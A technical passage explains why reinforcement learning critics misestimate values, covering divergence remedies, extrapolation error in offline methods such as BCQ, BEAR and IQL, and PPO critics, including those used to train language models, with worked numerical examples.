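An estimate within the possible range can still be inaccurate. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that achievable values in these games are usually much smaller than 100. A critic that outputs 90 for a state worth 10 is 80 too high, but this would not count as soft divergence.

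### Target networks

A target network delays the feedback in the two-state example but doesn't remove it, so w still diverges, but more slowly. Suppose training copies the online weight to the target network after every ten updates. Between copies, the target for the first state stays at 1.8 times the last copied weight, and w moves 65% of the way towards it. Each block of ten updates therefore multiplies w by about 1.52, compared with 2.16 without a target network. After 100 updates, w is about 66 times its starting value instead of 2,200 times.

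Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that linear off-policy learning converges if it uses a target network, ridge regularisation (a penalty that pulls the weights towards 0) and two limits on how large the weights can become in the target network's update. The proof also requires the features to be small enough and the target network to change much more slowly than the online network.

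The penalty can make the estimates much less accurate. In the two-state example, a penalty of strength 1 changes the weight that best fits the first state from 1.8 times the target network's weight to 0.9 times, so w now shrinks with each copy. This does no harm there because the correct answer is 0. But a single state with a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9 has a true value of 10. With the same penalty, learning is stable but settles where w = 1 + 0.9w − w, which gives w ≈ 0.91, about 9 too low.

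Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit on the remaining error, which depends on the penalty's strength and on how well the critic can represent the true values. Without the penalty, even a critic that converges can have an arbitrarily large error if the data distribution is far from the policy's and the critic cannot represent the true values exactly.

*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes another stable version of linear Q-learning, which combines a target network with truncation, a cap on the size of the estimates. Function approximation error also limits the accuracy of this version. The same work describes the theory of Q-learning with function approximation as still incomplete.

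### Gradient methods

An ordinary update treats the target as fixed, even though changing the weight also changes the target. Baird's residual-gradient method accounts for this by following the gradient of the squared Bellman error. In the two-state example, the Bellman error at the first state is −0.8w, and its square is smallest at w = 0. With α = 0.1, each update therefore shrinks w by 6.4%, even if training never visits the second state.

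This method is guaranteed to converge, but it can converge to different values than ordinary temporal-difference learning does. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues also found, when they minimised the Bellman error directly, that a low Bellman error doesn't ensure a low value error.

Gradient-TD methods follow the gradient of a different objective and use a second set of weights to help estimate that gradient. Yao (2023) notes in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* that these methods removed the divergence in Baird's example but converged very slowly there. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues observed that researchers had mostly not extended such solutions to nonlinear critics and that few people used them in practice.

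### Layer normalisation

Gallici and colleagues approached the problem by changing the network. Consider a small change in the weights that raises the critic's output by a at the current state and by b at the next state. The target rises by γb. The change tends to reinforce itself if, on average over the training data,

γab − a² > 0

In the two-state example, raising w by 1 gives a = 1 and b = 2, so the expression equals 2γ − 1, or 0.8 for γ = 0.9. The instability occurs because the change affects the next state more than the current one.

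Layer normalisation limits that effect. It shifts and rescales the signals within a layer separately for each input, so the vector entering the critic's final layer has a length of at most about 1. A change of length 1 in the final layer's weights then cannot change any output by more than about 1. With b at most 1, the expression cannot exceed γ²/4, which is about 0.2 for γ = 0.9. This limit holds whatever policy produced the data. A small penalty on the final layer's weights removes the remaining instability.

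A neural network's nonlinearity is a second source of instability. Gallici and colleagues prove that this source shrinks as the normalised layer widens, so learning with the penalty is stable for any width above some finite threshold. The proof doesn't show that a particular network used in practice is wide enough.

Combining layer normalisation with the penalty stabilised learning on Baird's counterexample. Layer normalisation accounted for most of the improvement, and the penalty had relatively little effect on its own. In all the other tasks tested, layer normalisation was sufficient without the penalty.

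Gallici and colleagues then built PQN (parallelised Q-network), which has no target network or large replay buffer. It collects data from many copies of the environment at once and trains on this recent experience. Its targets mix returns of different lengths, which worked much better than one-step targets. PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. It matched the median score of Rainbow, a more complex descendant of DQN, with much less computing time but somewhat more data. A version with a million-transition replay buffer reached the same final performance but took about six times as long to train.

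These results show that an agent can play well without a target network, but the Atari comparisons measured scores and didn't test whether PQN's value estimates are accurate. Gallici and colleagues point out that convergence doesn't imply zero value error. The later *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) keeps PQN's normalised learning without a target network and changes the part of the network that processes images.

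### Many updates on little data

Agents that make many updates per environment step can diverge even with two critics and target networks. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) showed this with SAC in a task where a robotic finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 random transitions, made between 25,000 and 100,000 updates without new data, and then resumed normal training.

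The critic's value estimates started at a reasonable level, then diverged drastically during the long series of updates. More updates led to larger estimates and worse performance afterwards. The estimates were too high even for state-action pairs in the training data. Overfitting to early experience alone does not explain this, because an overfitted critic should be accurate on those pairs.

Hussing and colleagues suspected that the growth starts when high estimates for actions missing from the data enter the targets and cause large updates. The optimiser, Adam, may then keep the estimates rising because it uses running averages of past gradients. To test the first part of this explanation, they forced the actor to stay close to the stored actions. The divergence became much smaller but didn't disappear. Weight penalties and dropout also helped only partly.

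They then divided the output of the critic's last hidden layer by its length, so that its length was always 1 and the final layer alone determined how large the values were. This stopped the divergence completely in the same experiment, and the estimates settled at about the right level. With rewards between 0 and 1, episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the average value should be about a tenth of the undiscounted return, and it was.

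The problem also occurs in ordinary training. When SAC made 32 updates per step on a task with a running humanoid, its estimates diverged at unpredictable times, sometimes long after the start. Across 15 tasks, normalisation improved scores considerably at both 8 and 32 updates per step. On especially difficult tasks with a simulated dog, SAC did no better than random behaviour, even when the researchers periodically reset its networks. The normalised agent learned these tasks well with only one update per step.

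Normalisation didn't solve every problem. Scores fell slightly when the number of updates rose from 8 to 32, and resetting the actor recovered much of the drop, which suggests the critic wasn't the only cause. In a hopping robot task, the normalised agent with two critics got stuck, while a version with a single critic learned well. Hussing and colleagues suspect that taking the minimum of the two critics made the estimates too pessimistic in that task. But in some other tasks, learning with a single normalised critic was unstable. They concluded that maximisation bias and divergence during optimisation are probably separate problems, and that an agent may need a remedy for each.

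## Extrapolation error in learning from a fixed dataset

Hussing and colleagues suspected that the divergence in their SAC experiment began with high estimates for actions missing from the data. Extrapolation error is the error in value estimates for state-action pairs that the training data do not cover. A neural network estimates a value for every action, but training can correct that estimate only where the data contain a reward and a next state. Everywhere else, the estimate depends on how the network generalises. The problem is worst in offline learning, where the agent can't collect the missing data.

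Extrapolation error can make a value estimate too high or too low, but an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate favors the errors that are too high. Suppose an unseen action is worth 5 and the network's output for it is equally likely to be 2 or 8. If a fixed policy takes this action, the critic's error averages zero. If the agent instead compares it with a familiar action that the critic correctly values at 5, it takes the unseen action only when the output is 8, which is 3 too high. Maximization bias comes from the same kind of selection, but its errors often come from noise that more samples would average out, whereas the fixed dataset has no samples of the unseen action.

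The error doesn't have to grow either. In the earlier two-state example, the values stored in a table were wrong but didn't diverge.

### How one invented value spreads

Suppose a dataset contains a transition from state A to state B with a reward of 0. At B, the data contain only the action "left", which ends the episode with a reward of 5. The action "right" would end the episode with a reward of 1, but the dataset has no example of it, and the network outputs a value of 20 for it.

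With γ = 0.9, the correct value at A is 4.5. Q-learning uses the critic's highest output at B, so its target at A is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The transition from A is in the data and the critic may fit this target perfectly, but the target depends on a reward that nobody observed. The state before A then gets a target of 16.2, and a state ten steps before A gets about 6.3 instead of the correct 1.6. The error shrinks with each step but reaches every recorded state that leads to A.

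Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express this as an inequality:

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

Here ζₖ is the absolute difference between the critic's output and Q* after k rounds of training, and δₖ is the error in fitting the latest target. Training directly reduces δₖ only on the recorded state-action pairs, but the maximum is taken over unseen pairs as well.

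When a critic's outputs share parameters, an overestimate can feed back and increase itself. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle in which inflated targets raise the values of recorded actions, which raises the outputs for similar unseen actions. Suppose each increase of 1 in the output at A also raises the output for going right at B by 0.5. Starting from 4.5, the value at A then settles at about 29 instead of 18. If the output at B rises by 1.2 instead of 0.5, the value at A never settles, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. In either case, the finished agent goes right at B, and its true return from A is 0.9.

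### Three causes

The term comes from *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019), which attributes extrapolation error to a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions the current policy would visit. The paper's usage is somewhat broader than the definition above, since two of its three causes can also affect state-action pairs in the data.

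Absent data is the cause in the example. Without similar transitions nearby, the estimate for an action can be arbitrarily wrong.

Biased transition estimates arise when outcomes depend on chance and the dataset has few examples of them. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 1. If the dataset contains two attempts and one was rewarded, the critic learns a value of 5.

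Training can also give too little weight to the transitions the new policy would encounter. It usually draws transitions uniformly from the dataset, so the fit is best where the behaviour policy, which collected the data, spent most of its time. If 99% of the transitions come from a part of a maze that the new policy never enters, the average training error can be tiny while the estimates along the new policy's route are poor. Giving more weight to transitions on that route helps only if the dataset contains them.

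### The decision process that the dataset defines

With a table in place of a network, the outcome is exact. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different decision process, which the dataset defines. In that process, the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ is the share of recorded attempts that did so:

p(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

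N is the number of times each combination appears in the dataset. If the dataset has no record of an action being taken in a state, taking it there ends the episode immediately and gives a reward equal to the table's initial value for that state-action pair.

The learned values are therefore correct for a different problem from the real one. If the table starts at 20 for going right at B, they are correct for a problem in which going right there really has a value of 20. Starting every entry at 0 can also distort the comparison between actions. In a task where every step has a reward of −1 and the recorded actions are worth about −10, any untried action looks best because its entry is still 0.

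Fujimoto and colleagues also showed that for a policy's values to be free of this error whatever the rewards are, the dataset's transition probabilities must equal the true ones at every state-action pair the policy visits. If each action has a single fixed outcome, one recorded attempt at each pair is enough, so a critic can exactly evaluate any policy that uses only recorded pairs. If outcomes are random, an exact match may take infinitely many samples.

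This suggests restricting Q-learning's maximum to recorded actions. If outcomes are deterministic and the dataset includes at least one action for every non-final state it reaches, the restricted version converges to the best policy that stays within the data. That policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the dataset. In the example, the value at A becomes 4.5 and the agent goes left. The value would still be 4.5 if going right were really worth 50, so the restricted critic doesn't generally estimate the real environment's Q*.

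### Three experiments in Hopper

To see what happens with neural networks, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG agents in Hopper without letting them act in the environment. They used three datasets:

| Experiment | Data | Result for the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Every transition from a million steps of DDPG training with strong exploration noise | Worse than the agent that collected the data, with highly unstable value estimates |
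| Concurrent | The replay buffer of a second DDPG agent, which acts and learns at the same time | Worse than the second agent in every trial, with diverging value estimates |
| Imitation | A million transitions from a trained DDPG expert | Value estimates diverged rapidly and the agent failed to learn |

In the concurrent experiment, both agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same data, yet the agent that collected the data had highly stable value estimates. DDPG's tendency to overestimate in Hopper, even on data it collects itself, can't explain the difference, because both agents used DDPG. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that a difference between the two initial policies was enough to cause it. When the collecting agent's critic overrates an action, its actor tends to take that action, and the result enters the buffer. The offline agent's critic overrates other actions, which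 the buffer may never contain.

The imitation experiment shows that a critic can learn poorly from expert data. An expert rarely makes mistakes, so its data contain little evidence that other actions are worse. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with SAC, which takes the minimum of two critics. When trained on expert data from HalfCheetah, SAC earned negative returns while its value estimates became large and positive. A larger dataset didn't help. More data from the same expert mostly adds examples of the same actions.

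Data from a random policy cover far more actions, and TD3 often learned well from them in Kumar and colleagues' tests. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, found a similar effect in a three-dimensional navigation task. When random actions replaced a quarter of the expert's, offline reinforcement learning agents' returns improved or stayed the same, while an agent that imitated the data got worse.

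Gulcehre and colleagues also tried to separate extrapolation error from maximization bias. They trained Double DQN on fixed Atari datasets and compared its estimates with the returns its policy earned. Double DQN overestimated severely, and the overestimation grew as they reduced the data. A critic whose target used the next action from the dataset overestimated far less. Because Double DQN is supposed to remove maximization bias, they concluded that extrapolation was the main source of error.

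The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Tests on 57 Atari games showed that Double DQN removes only part of the maximization bias, and smaller datasets also make the estimates for recorded actions noisier. The alternative critic avoids both problems because its target doesn't choose an action. It also estimates the value of the behaviour policy, but the experiment compared those estimates with the returns of an improved policy and used an error measure that counted every underestimate as zero. The experiment does establish that choosing actions inside the target causes much larger overestimates when data are scarce.

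### Correction through acting

An agent that can act would soon correct the example's error. Because the critic outputs 20 for going right at B, the agent would go right, receive a reward of 1, and store the transition. Training would then pull the output towards 1 and, through the targets, lower the value at A. Fujimoto and colleagues note that an online agent can benefit from such errors because they lead it to try new actions.

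The correction takes time, however, and some errors do harm before they are corrected. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) found extrapolation error in an agent that was collecting its own data in the Ant task. The agent, TD7, extends TD3 with a learned representation of each state-action pair, which gives the critic hundreds of additional inputs that depend on the action. Performance rose overall, but large drops in reward coincided with jumps in the estimated value. The number of action-dependent inputs and the size of the replay buffer both affected the stability of the estimates.

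Their remedy was to limit the next-state estimate in the target to the range of the critic's outputs on recorded pairs. If those outputs lie between 0 and 300, an output of 900 for an unseen action enters the target as 300. This stabilised the estimates in Ant. An unseen action worth 10 could still enter the target at 300, so the limit only bounds the error until the agent's experience corrects it.

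### Keeping the policy near the data: BCQ and BEAR

An offline agent has to avoid the errors in advance. BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), the method that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed in 2019, extends the restricted maximum to continuous actions, where the exact same action rarely appears twice. It works in three steps:

1. A generative network, trained on the dataset, proposes several actions that resemble those recorded in similar states.
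2. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small fixed range to raise the critic's output.
3. The agent takes the adjusted action with the highest output.

BCQ uses the same procedure at the next state to compute the target. For each candidate action, it takes a weighted average of two critics' outputs, with more weight on the lower one. With a weight of 0.75 on the lower output, outputs of 10 and 14 give 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 14 = 11. BCQ then uses the highest of these averages in the target.

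BCQ estimates the value of choosing the best of a few actions that resemble those in the data, and lowers the estimate where its two critics disagree. If it considers only one proposed action and cannot adjust it, the policy imitates the data. The method approaches Q-learning as the number of proposals grows without limit and the allowed adjustment expands to cover every action.

In the three dataset settings and a fourth with noisy expert data, BCQ was the only method tested that always matched or beat the behaviour policy. Its value estimates in Hopper were also highly stable. Plain imitation did better than BCQ on the clean expert data. In the fourth setting, the expert acted randomly 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ strongly outperformed this expert after training on only 100,000 transitions.

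Kumar and colleagues argue that requiring a policy to stay close to the behaviour policy's distribution of actions is too strict. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a bad action 90% of the time and a good one 10%. A policy that must keep similar proportions will mostly take the bad action, even though the data contain enough examples of the good one to evaluate it. Their method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), aims only to keep the policy within the support of the data, meaning the actions the behaviour policy takes with more than negligible probability. The policy may then take the good action every time.

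In practice, BEAR limits a statistical distance between a few actions sampled from the actor and a few from the dataset. With small samples, this distance depends mainly on whether the actor's actions fall in the same region as the data, and less on how often each one occurs. Samples of four or five actions worked best.

BEAR's critic approximates the value of the best policy within the support of the data. Kumar and colleagues' bound on its error has one term that grows as the permitted policies move away from the data and another that grows as the restriction excludes better policies. Loosening the restriction increases the first term and reduces the second, so the critic can't have both a small extrapolation error and values close to Q* unless the data cover good behaviour.

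On a million transitions from a partly trained policy, BEAR consistently beat BCQ and TD3, while BCQ often performed much like plain imitation. BEAR learned from both random and near-optimal data, whereas BCQ did poorly on random data and TD3 failed on near-optimal data. But BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long training runs, so its constraint didn't remove every source of instability. Other offline methods lower the critic's outputs for unseen actions, as CQL does, or subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

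### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids extrapolation error by never evaluating the critic on unseen actions during training. A target that uses the dataset's own next action also avoids unseen actions, but it only yields the value of the behaviour policy. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) gets closer to the value of the best recorded action by changing how it averages over recorded actions.

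It trains a state-value function V on the critic's outputs for recorded actions, with a squared error that counts more when V is too low:

loss = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise, so errors have weight τ when V is below Q and 1 − τ when V is above Q. The value that minimises this loss is called an expectile. It is the mean when τ = 0.5 and rises towards the highest recorded action value as τ approaches 1.

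If the recorded actions in a state are worth either 0 or 10, IQL's value for the state depends on τ and on how common the better action is:

| Share of actions worth 10 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 5 |

The critic then learns from the target r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues keep these two steps separate because a high target can come from a lucky transition instead of a good action. Fitting an expectile to the targets would favour both, whereas separate steps average over lucky and unlucky transitions and favour only better actions.

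An expectile is a weighted average, so in the ideal case V equals the true value of a policy that chooses among the recorded actions, giving extra probability to those worth more than V. In the bottom right cell of the table, this policy takes the better action half the time, for a value of 5. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V never exceeds the value of the best policy within the data and approaches it as τ approaches 1. For τ between 0.5 and 1, the ideal estimate lies between the behaviour policy's value and the best value the data allow. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes IQL's estimates both as upper bounds and as conservative, but the proof supports neither description.

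IQL's final policy differs from the implicit policy that its critic evaluates. IQL trains its actor to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose value exceeds V, and a separate setting controls how much more. If that setting is high, the actor in the example takes the better action almost every time and earns nearly 10, while V remains at 5. So the critic can be accurate for the implicit policy and still give the wrong return for the agent.

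The choice of τ matters most when no single recorded episode shows a good route. In a small maze, Kostrikov and colleagues used one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The behaviour policy's value fell to nearly zero a short way from the goal, but IQL with τ = 0.95 closely matched the optimal values. They also used six datasets, two from each of three other mazes, in which a simulated four-legged robot often has to combine parts of different trajectories. IQL's normalised scores totalled 378, against 304 for CQL and 125 for a method that learns the behaviour policy's value and improves that policy once. In nine walking and running tasks with many good trajectories, the totals were 692 for IQL, 699 for CQL and 685 for the third method.

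### The edge of the action range

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines where in the action space the errors become large. It distinguishes unseen actions that lie between recorded ones from those outside the region the recorded actions enclose. Between recorded actions, the data constrain the critic from several sides. Outside that region, the output of a network with the common ReLU activation function tends to continue in a straight line, so if it is rising at the edge of the data, it keeps rising.

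To test this, the study trained critics with only recorded actions in the targets, then trained a policy to maximise each critic's output. It measured how far actions lay from the centre of the permitted range, as a share of the maximum possible distance:

| Dataset | Recorded actions | Actions that maximise the critic | The same with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
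| Robotic hand with a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In all four datasets, the maximising actions lay almost at the limit of what the robot can do. The same result in such different tasks suggests that the networks' extrapolation is responsible, although an extreme action can be a good one, so distance from the centre doesn't measure value error. Layer normalisation barely changed where the maximum was.

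The study's method, PARS, trains the critic to output the lowest possible return for actions far outside the permitted range, so that its output slopes downwards beyond the data. PARS also multiplies the rewards by a constant, which, together with layer normalisation, makes the network treat unseen actions as less similar to recorded ones. Neither change adds information about the value of unseen actions. In the study's toy example, the true function keeps rising outside the data, so predictions close to zero there are too low. These low predictions are useful because they stop the policy from choosing actions outside the data.

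### Value learning and the choice of action

Researchers continue to treat errors in the target as a central obstacle. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) assume that unseen next actions cause errors to accumulate. They shift each next action slightly towards a high-value action on which two critics agree, and report that this improves two existing offline methods. The improvement is evidence that the choice of next action still matters, but it doesn't show whether value learning limits offline agents more than other parts of training do.

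How much value learning matters seems to depend on the task. In the large mazes, IQL's advantage over the one-step method suggests that it matters, because the behaviour policy's values contain too little information about distant goals. On the full Atari datasets, however, Double DQN and the critic that used recorded next actions achieved similar median scores, even though Double DQN overestimated far more. The largest improvement there came from adding a training term that ranks recorded actions from successful episodes above the alternatives, which directly affects the action the agent picks.

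The 2025 measurements also suggest that the problem lies in how actions are chosen. Those critics' targets never included unseen actions, so extrapolated values could not spread backwards through the data. The policies still moved to the edge of the action range as soon as they maximised the critics' outputs.

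## Approximation error in critics that take no maximum

An actor that searches for the action with the highest critic output tends to choose actions that the critic overestimates. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which researchers use to train simulated robots and language models, doesn't search its critic this way. Its critic outputs one value V(s) for each state, so the actor has no action values to compare. The agent collects experience with its current policy, uses it to update the actor and the critic, and then discards it.

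PPO makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was worse. The difference is the advantage. If the critic outputs 5 and the return is 8, the advantage is 3. PPO usually calculates it with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the temporal-difference errors δ from the current step onwards and gives later ones less weight:

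Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the critic's estimates at later states cancel out, and the advantage is the return minus V(sₜ). At lower values of λ, the advantage depends more on those estimates and less on distant rewards. The critic's target is V(sₜ) plus the advantage.

When a critic doesn't select the largest of several noisy estimates, the argument for maximization bias doesn't apply, and the critic's errors can be positive or negative. They can still be large, for at least four reasons.

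### Four sources of error

If a critic has to give two states the same output, minimising squared error sets that output to the average of their values, weighted by how often each state occurs. Suppose the two states are worth 0 and 10, and the agent is in the first one 80% of the time. The best output is then 2, which is 2 too high for the first state and 8 too low for the second. If a new policy visits them equally often, the best output becomes 5, although neither state's value has changed.

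The critic's estimate also lags behind the policy. Suppose an agent's success rate rises by 2 percentage points per round of training, and the critic closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and the true rate each round. The estimate will eventually be 18 points too low after each round, until the improvement slows. If the agent is getting worse, the estimate is too high for the same reason.

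Bootstrapped targets preserve the bias of the critic's initial values. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at the end and nothing before, the agent always succeeds, and γ is 1. The true value of every state is 1, but the critic starts at 0.5 for all of them. With λ = 1, the target 100 steps before the end is 1, but with λ = 0.95 it is 0.5 + 0.95¹⁰⁰ × 0.5, or about 0.503, so training barely changes the estimate there.

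Rare states get little weight in training. If a state makes up one in a thousand steps, an error of 10 there adds 0.1 to the average squared error. An error of 0.5 in all the other states adds about 0.25, so halving those small errors lowers the average more than removing the large one.

A state's value has no weight if the policy never visits that state. Young and Sutton (2020) show in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* how this can lead an agent to the worst available policy. In their example, the agent first chooses whether to go left, through states B and D, or right, through C and E. Its critic must give the same output for B and E, and the same output for C and D.

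| State | True value | Output after training on the left route | Output after training on the right route |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (first on the left) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D (second on the left) | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| C (first on the right) | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| E (second on the right) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The agent compares the outputs for B and C and goes to the state with the higher one. B has the higher output in both cases, so the agent always goes left and earns 0, while going right would earn 2. The critic's outputs are exactly right for every state on the route it trained on, and it learned from full returns, so bootstrapping did not cause the error.

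PPO is less exposed to this failure because it adjusts the probabilities of actions it has tried and doesn't use value estimates for states it hasn't reached.

### Delusional bias in Q-learning

Shared parameters cause a related problem in Q-learning that Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named delusional bias in 2018. Q-learning's target contains a maximum, but this bias can occur without noise. It arises because the target can combine the values of action choices that no single policy available to the critic could make together.

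Suppose an agent can go left or right, and its critic estimates the value of each action by adding one number for the state to another for the action. The critic ranks left and right in the same order in every state, so an agent that follows it must always go left or always go right. In the first state, going left ends the episode with a reward of 1, and going right leads to a second state, where left earns 10 and right earns 0. Always going left earns 1 and always going right earns 0, while going right and then left would earn 10.

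If the critic outputs 10 for going left in the second state, the target for going right in the first state is also 10 (with γ = 1). Earning that 10 would require going right and then left, which the agent cannot do. Double Q-learning wouldn't help, since a second critic with the same structure would also choose left in the second state.

*ConQUR* (2020) describes an example from the 2018 work in which a linear critic cannot represent the best policy overall. The best policy it can represent has a value of 0.5, but Q-learning converges to one with a value of 0.3. *ConQUR* attributes this gap to Q-learning's inability to find the best representable policy, not to approximation error. The gap still depends on the approximator's limits, because a table could represent any combination of choices.

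Young and Sutton consider delusional bias closely related to their own examples, in which changing the policy makes the old values unreliable even without bootstrapping.

### Value networks in simulated robot tasks

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested how accurate such critics were. They trained agents with PPO and its predecessor TRPO on simulated walking and hopping robots, then measured the critic's average relative error on states it hadn't trained on.

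The critics matched their GAE targets closely, but their outputs differed from the returns by about 50%. A close match to a target that contains the network's own output is weak evidence of accuracy, as is a low Bellman error. Some of the 50% could be chance variation in the returns.

The error against returns was small on the training data itself, which suggests that the networks generalised poorly from the roughly 2,000 steps the agent collected in each round.

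An inaccurate critic can still help because PPO uses its estimate as a baseline, which is subtracted from the return. Subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the action leaves the actor's average update unchanged but can make individual updates less noisy. If returns are 90 or 110 with equal probability, their average square is 10,100. Subtracting the correct value of 100 reduces the average square to 100, and subtracting 50 still reduces it to 2,600.

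Ilyas and colleagues compared three baselines: the agent's own value network, a much more accurate one that they fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy, and zero. The accurate baseline made the updates far more consistent. The agent's own network gave only a small improvement over zero at the usual sample size, yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. Ilyas and colleagues therefore asked whether the value network does more than reduce variance, but left the question open.

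Later work supports the view that this inaccuracy limits performance. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, report that value networks still fit actual returns poorly. When the researchers searched among slightly altered copies of the network for one that fit better, their agents learned from less data and earned higher returns.

### Initialisation bias in language-model critics

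When PPO trains a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In reasoning tasks, the reward usually comes only at the end, when a program checks the answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and γ is 1, the true value of a partial response is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

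*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the critic is typically another copy of the language model that outputs one number per token. In training on human preferences, the return usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the critic estimates the reward minus that penalty.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, investigated why PPO failed on problems that require long reasoning. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its scores fell. The checking program did not take length into account, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages and found them higher for earlier tokens.

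They traced this pattern to the common shortcut of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give low scores to incomplete ones. When it is used as a critic, its estimates are therefore too low early in a response and rise as the response gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same.

Suppose the true value is 0.5 throughout a three-token response, but the critic outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The average temporal-difference errors are 0.2, 0.2 and 0. With λ = 0.95, the average advantages are 0.39, 0.2 and 0, when all three should be 0. Because the critic underestimates the early values, PPO overestimates the advantages of the early tokens.

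Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, makes two changes to PPO. The first, value pretraining, freezes the policy and trains the critic on the final rewards of the policy's responses before normal training begins. The second sets λ to 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the actor's advantages, so the critic learns directly from the final reward while the actor gets less noisy updates.

They argue that using the critic this way adds no bias to the actor's updates. This is true of the output subtracted at the current token. But with λ = 0.95, the advantage also contains the critic's outputs at later tokens, and errors in those bias the updates.

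Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and added five more. One of them adjusts the actor's λ to the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens and 0.98 for 1,000, so the final reward still has an effect in long responses. They also set the critic's learning rate to twice the actor's so it could keep up with the changing policy.

Both studies trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The scores are average percentages of correct answers:

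| Version | VC-PPO study | VAPO study |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without value pretraining | Not reported | 11 |
| Full method without separate settings of λ | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

The drop from 60 to 11 is strong evidence that the critic's starting point matters. The evidence for separate settings of λ is less clear in the VC-PPO study. The score of 29.4 is also the score for λ = 1 in both the actor and the critic, so the drop to 29.4 may reflect noisier actor updates instead of a worse critic. Longer pretraining didn't always help. In a shorter comparison, scores were 20.6 after 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 after 100 and 25.1 after 150. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline after 100 steps to possible overfitting.

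VAPO's advantage may depend on the setup. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it as a baseline in *TPPO*, using smaller Qwen models. Averaged over seven mathematics tests, VAPO scored 32.0 with the 4-billion-parameter model, against 34.6 for PPO, and 37.6 with the 8-billion-parameter model, against 37.5. Their PPO critic already learned from full returns, so VAPO had less to correct.

### Can a trained critic recognise a good step?

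Even without the initial bias, a critic may still fail to distinguish useful reasoning steps from harmful ones. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested this on mathematics problems by comparing a PPO critic's value for each step with the average result of 256 continuations from that step. By the end of training, the critic's value was within 0.05 of this average for about 65% of steps. The critic often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never succeeded and low values to promising ones.

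They also sampled five possible next steps and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

Yet the critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its outputs account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally indicate a well-trained critic. A critic can reach such values without being able to compare steps. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 for every step of an easy problem and 0.05 for every step of a hard one has an explained variance of 0.81, even though it gives all possible next steps in a problem the same value.

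The critic's error grew as the reasoning went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied.

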